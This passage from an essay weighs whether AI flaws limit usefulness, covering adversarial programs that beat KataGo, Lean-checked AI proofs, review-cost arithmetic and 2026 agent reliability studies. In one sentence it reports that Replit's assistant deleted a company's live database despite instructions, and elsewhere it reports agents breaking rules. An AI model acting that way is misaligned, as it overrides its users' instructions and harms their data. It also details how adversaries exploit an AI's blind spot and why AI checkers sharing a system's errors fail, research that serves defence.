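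However, a theoretical explanation for a limit does not prove that the limit is real. The estimate of 10^30 years of weather records was based on a calculation, and Bar-Hillel offered a proof that no program could translate "the box was in the pen". Both failed because they assumed that future systems would work in a particular way. The theorems about hallucination have the same weakness when people apply them to chatbots that can abstain or look things up. Shannon's proof is safer because it covers every code, including those nobody had yet invented.

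Nor does a lack of theory mean that progress will continue. Nobody proved in 1958 that airliners would get no faster, but they haven't.

Five cases can't establish how often any of this happens. Even if the four technological cases had been a random sample, a pattern that holds half the time would have a 1 in 16 chance of appearing in all four. But these cases are famous because their limits held and because engineers understand them well, so they probably make real limits look easier to recognise in advance than they usually are. A fair estimate would require a list of claimed limits, recorded when people first made the claims and including forgotten ones, along with what happened to each.

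## What remaining flaws do to usefulness

A remaining flaw can make an AI system too unreliable to work unsupervised, even if it doesn't affect the system's best work. In 2026, AI models settled mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades, while agents in customer-service tests still got charges and refunds wrong.

### Weak players that beat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's stones. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public in 2022, plays far better than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat KataGo.

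One adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind. It won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead, although it was trained with only 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers allowed KataGo to pass only if passing could no longer change the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

Another adversary found a flaw that was much harder to block. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. It won 97% of 1,000 games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of 50 games. KataGo typically rated its chance of winning above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

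Both adversaries were poor Go players that lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the research team learned the ring trick from the recorded games and, without help from a computer, won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would let a professional beat practically anyone.

In December 2022 KataGo's developers began starting 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023 the original adversary won none of its 50 games against a new version that looked only a little way ahead. But after more training, the adversary won 47% of 400 games against the same version at a superhuman setting. Each gain in its win rate took more computing power than before, so Wang and colleagues thought that much more practice of this kind might mean that beating KataGo would take an impractical amount of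 computing power.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested three defences, one of which replaced KataGo's neural network with a different design. A defended program could resist the original attack, but an adversary retrained with 8% of the computing power used for the defence beat it with a slight variation of that attack.

This flaw outlasted several repairs, yet it did not limit how well KataGo plays ordinary games. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the flaw before them. The flaw hardly affects a player who uses KataGo to analyse games, but someone who bets on KataGo against an opponent who knows how to exploit it could lose every time. Good average results are not enough to detect this kind of danger, because an opponent can choose the one situation that the program handles badly.

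### Proofs that a computer can check

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in mathematics. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly beating the standard approximations is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quoted Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". Aaronson added that apparently no human had yet understood more than a few of the released proofs, if any.

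Mathematicians could still rely on the result because it came with a version in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* explains that a formal proof breaks an argument into steps so basic that a computer can check each one. If a step doesn't follow, the computer rejects the proof, however persuasive the accompanying prose is.

In November, Anthropic's models proved the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which extends an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. The proof is 17.4 million lines of Lean long, according to Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). At one line per second, a person would need about 200 days without sleep to read it.

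OpenAI's model made many mistakes. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that it tried about 4,000 problems, so it produced a publishable result on only about 9% of them. Fourteen of the released proofs needed repairs. OpenAI also withdrew three manuscripts within a day because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). Leech and colleagues found complete Lean proofs for 42% of the results, while Quanta Magazine put the share at about a third. In its notes on the release, quoted in *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), OpenAI warned that some results without Lean proofs "could have issues".

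A good checker makes a high error rate harmless because wrong answers never reach the user. Suppose a model is right with probability p, and the checker passes every right answer but also passes a share f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is then

p / (p + (1 − p) × f)

| Model is right | Checker misses no errors | Checker misses 1% of errors | Checker misses 10% of errors |
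|---|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 100% | 92% | 53% |
| 50% of the time | 100% | 99% | 91% |
| 90% of the time | 100% | 99.9% | 99% |

With a perfect checker, the model's error rate affects only how much computing power it takes to get a correct answer, which can be small. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result used about as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro. But if a tired human reviewer misses one error in ten, a model that is usually wrong is nearly useless, because almost half of the accepted answers are wrong.

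Lean checks that a proof establishes its formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement is the one they wanted. This became an issue when OpenAI submitted a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, a part of particle physics, exists in a mathematically rigorous form. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that a committee of physicists found OpenAI's first formal statement slightly too weak. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

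Checking a statement is usually much less work than checking a proof. Another of OpenAI's October results, a major step towards the Riemann hypothesis, has a 199-page paper but a nine-line formal statement.

### When people have to do the checking

Most work has no equivalent of Lean, the automatic proof checker. A lawyer who signs a brief has to read it, and an editor has to check an article's facts. In these cases a remaining flaw can put a ceiling on practical use, even if the system keeps getting more capable.

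Suppose an AI system does a job almost instantly, but a person must review the result, and the review takes 30% as long as doing the job by hand. The work then can't get done more than 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as fast as before. This is similar to Amdahl's law in computer engineering, under which speeding up one part of a process helps only until the other parts take up nearly all the time.

The actual speed-up is lower because some results fail the review. If the system is right with probability p, review takes a share r of the original time, and a person redoes each failed job from scratch, the speed-up is

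1 / (r + 1 − p)

| System is right | Review takes 30% | Review takes 10% | Review takes 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% of the time | 2.5 times | 5.0 times | 9.1 times |
| 99% of the time | 3.2 times | 9.1 times | 50 times |
| Always | 3.3 times | 10 times | 100 times |

When reviewing the AI's work takes 30% as long as doing the task by hand, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% improves the speed-up only from 2.5 to 3.2 times. Users might see this as a plateau, although the system now makes a tenth as many errors. When review takes 1% as long, the same improvement raises the speed-up from 9 to 50 times.

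The ceiling disappears once people can safely stop reviewing every result. If an uncaught error costs as much as ten jobs, skipping review is worthwhile when fewer than about one result in 30 is wrong. If it costs as much as 1,000 jobs, the threshold is about one in 3,300. Each further nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) may therefore bring little benefit for years, until the system passes the threshold for a particular use and the benefit jumps.

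A system that could flag its own likely mistakes would help even earlier. Suppose it is right 90% of the time and flags 20% of its results as doubtful, including all its errors. People could then review only the flagged results, which would take 6% of the original time, and the speed-up would rise from 2.5 to 6.3 times.

### How reliable agents were in 2026

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured whether agents have this sort of self-knowledge, along with other qualities that an average success rate leaves out. They chose twelve measures in four groups:

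- *Consistency* covers whether repeated runs of a task give the same outcome, follow similar steps and cost similar amounts.
- *Robustness* covers whether success survives faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions.
- *Predictability* covers whether an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate and is higher for its successes than for its failures.
- *Safety* covers how often an agent breaks rules and how much harm results.

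If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, its outcome consistency for that task is (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. An agent that always fails gets the maximum score of 1, because the formula measures only repeatability.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from a test called GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They ran each task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways and made the tools fail at random. Over those 24 months the models became substantially more accurate, but their overall reliability score rose only a little, with a moderate rise on the customer-service tasks and hardly any on GAIA. The researchers called this an "industry-wide plateau".

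Some parts of the score improved more than others. Newer models stated their confidence more accurately and broke far fewer rules. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. On GAIA, agents got no better at giving their successes higher confidence than their failures, the skill that would let people review only the doubtful results.

The plateau is weaker evidence of a ceiling than it appears. Safety improved markedly, but the researchers left it out of the overall score so that an average wouldn't hide rare disasters. Most models already did nearly as well with faulty tools or changed formats as without them, so those parts of the score had little room to rise. An agent also loses points for reaching the right answer by a different route each time, which matters to an auditor but not to most customers. The researchers acknowledge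 that other measures, tests and agent designs could give different results. METR's 80% time horizons, a simpler measure of reliability, had grown about as fast as its 50% horizons.

Even so, the study explains why an agent can be popular as an assistant but unacceptable as a replacement for a person. Programmers widely adopted AI coding assistants despite their mistakes because a person reviews the code before it takes effect. When an agent handles refunds on its own, nobody reviews its decisions first. Replit's AI assistant, for instance, deleted a company's live database despite instructions not to.

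### The slowest step sets the pace

Checking is one of several steps between an AI model's output and something people use. Economists call a process a chain of weak links when its slowest steps limit its overall output. If a company writes, reviews and releases ten features a month, and AI triples only the speed of writing, it may still release only ten.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) looked for this effect among more than 100,000 software developers. They matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar ones who hadn't, and counted commits, the individual changes programmers save to a project. Tools that complete a line of code raised commits by 40%. Adding interactive agents brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

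Gains in coding shrank on the way to a finished product. According to MIT Sloan, 180% more coding activity led to 50% more projects and only 30% more releases. In four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose moderately, but total app use didn't increase.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. At zero, each unit of output needs fixed amounts of both, and higher values mean easier replacement. Under a standard economic formula with an elasticity of 0.25, if human effort stays the same and 2.8 times as much coding raises releases by 30%, then even unlimited coding would raise them by only about 33%.

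That is a ceiling on use as long as nothing else changes, and AI's mistakes explain only part of it. People also have to decide what to build, get approval for it and find customers, and a flawless coding agent wouldn't give those customers more time to use new apps. Agents may save their work in smaller pieces than people do, in which case the 180% overstates how much more they write.

Kapoor and Narayanan, two members of Rabanser's team, make a broader case for slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that several "speed limits" delay the economic impact of a new AI ability. Companies have to build products around it, change how their staff work and comply with regulations. Kapoor and Narayanan therefore doubt predictions that AI will soon eliminate large numbers of jobs.

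These speed limits would also slow a system that never made a mistake, so slow adoption is poor evidence that AI's flaws are permanent. The limits also don't apply equally to everyone. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for an organisation to adopt anything. An attacker may also tolerate a high error rate if failed attempts have little consequence and one success is enough. Residual flaws may therefore limit honest uses of AI more than malicious ones.

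### Ways to reduce the cost of checking

Checking can become easier, and in mathematics it did within months. In February, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and noted that they were hard to verify without expert review. In May, experts found many errors in Meta's attempt to translate 26 mathematics textbooks into formal proofs with AI. By September, Anthropic's agents could correctly translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a formal proof in 11 days, and by November they could do it in 30 hours.

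Formal checking has also helped with proofs written by people. In 2013 Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number above 5 is the sum of three primes, but his argument grew to more than 500 pages. Quanta Magazine reports that a formal check confirmed it in November 2026.

Checking AI work takes more effort when people can't state in advance what counts as correct. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues gave an example from May 2026, when Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for about $917. Google didn't release the code, the full instructions or the agents' logs, so outsiders couldn't judge the system's quality or tell whether the agents had copied existing software. Even with the code, experts would need a long time to judge this.

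Designers can also change the task so that the flaw matters less. For KataGo, the rule about passing stopped that adversary completely without retraining the network. In the customer-service tests, wrong charges and refunds were the most common rule violation. A company could have ordinary software calculate the amount and let the agent handle only the conversation. It could also limit agents to reversible actions, or have them ask a person for help, as robotaxis do. These changes raise the ceiling on practical use, though each gives up some of the freedom that makes an agent useful.

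AI systems can also review each other's work. Suppose one model is wrong 10% of the time and a second model catches 95% of those errors. Only 0.5% of the results would be wrong, without any human review. But if the second model shares a fifth of the first model's mistakes and never catches those, while still catching 95% of the rest, 2.4% of the results would be wrong. That might be good enough for an internal memo but not for a court filing. Rabanser and colleagues used an AI judge for their safety measures and listed its reliability as a limitation.

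KataGo's defeats show the danger of a checker that makes the same mistakes as the system it checks. When KataGo looks ahead, it is in effect checking its first choice of move, but it judges the resulting positions with the same network that chose the move. That network misjudged the rings, which is probably why examining 10 million positions so often failed to prevent a loss. An AI reviewer is more useful if it can test the work in a different way, such as by running a program, opening a cited source or translating an argument into Lean.
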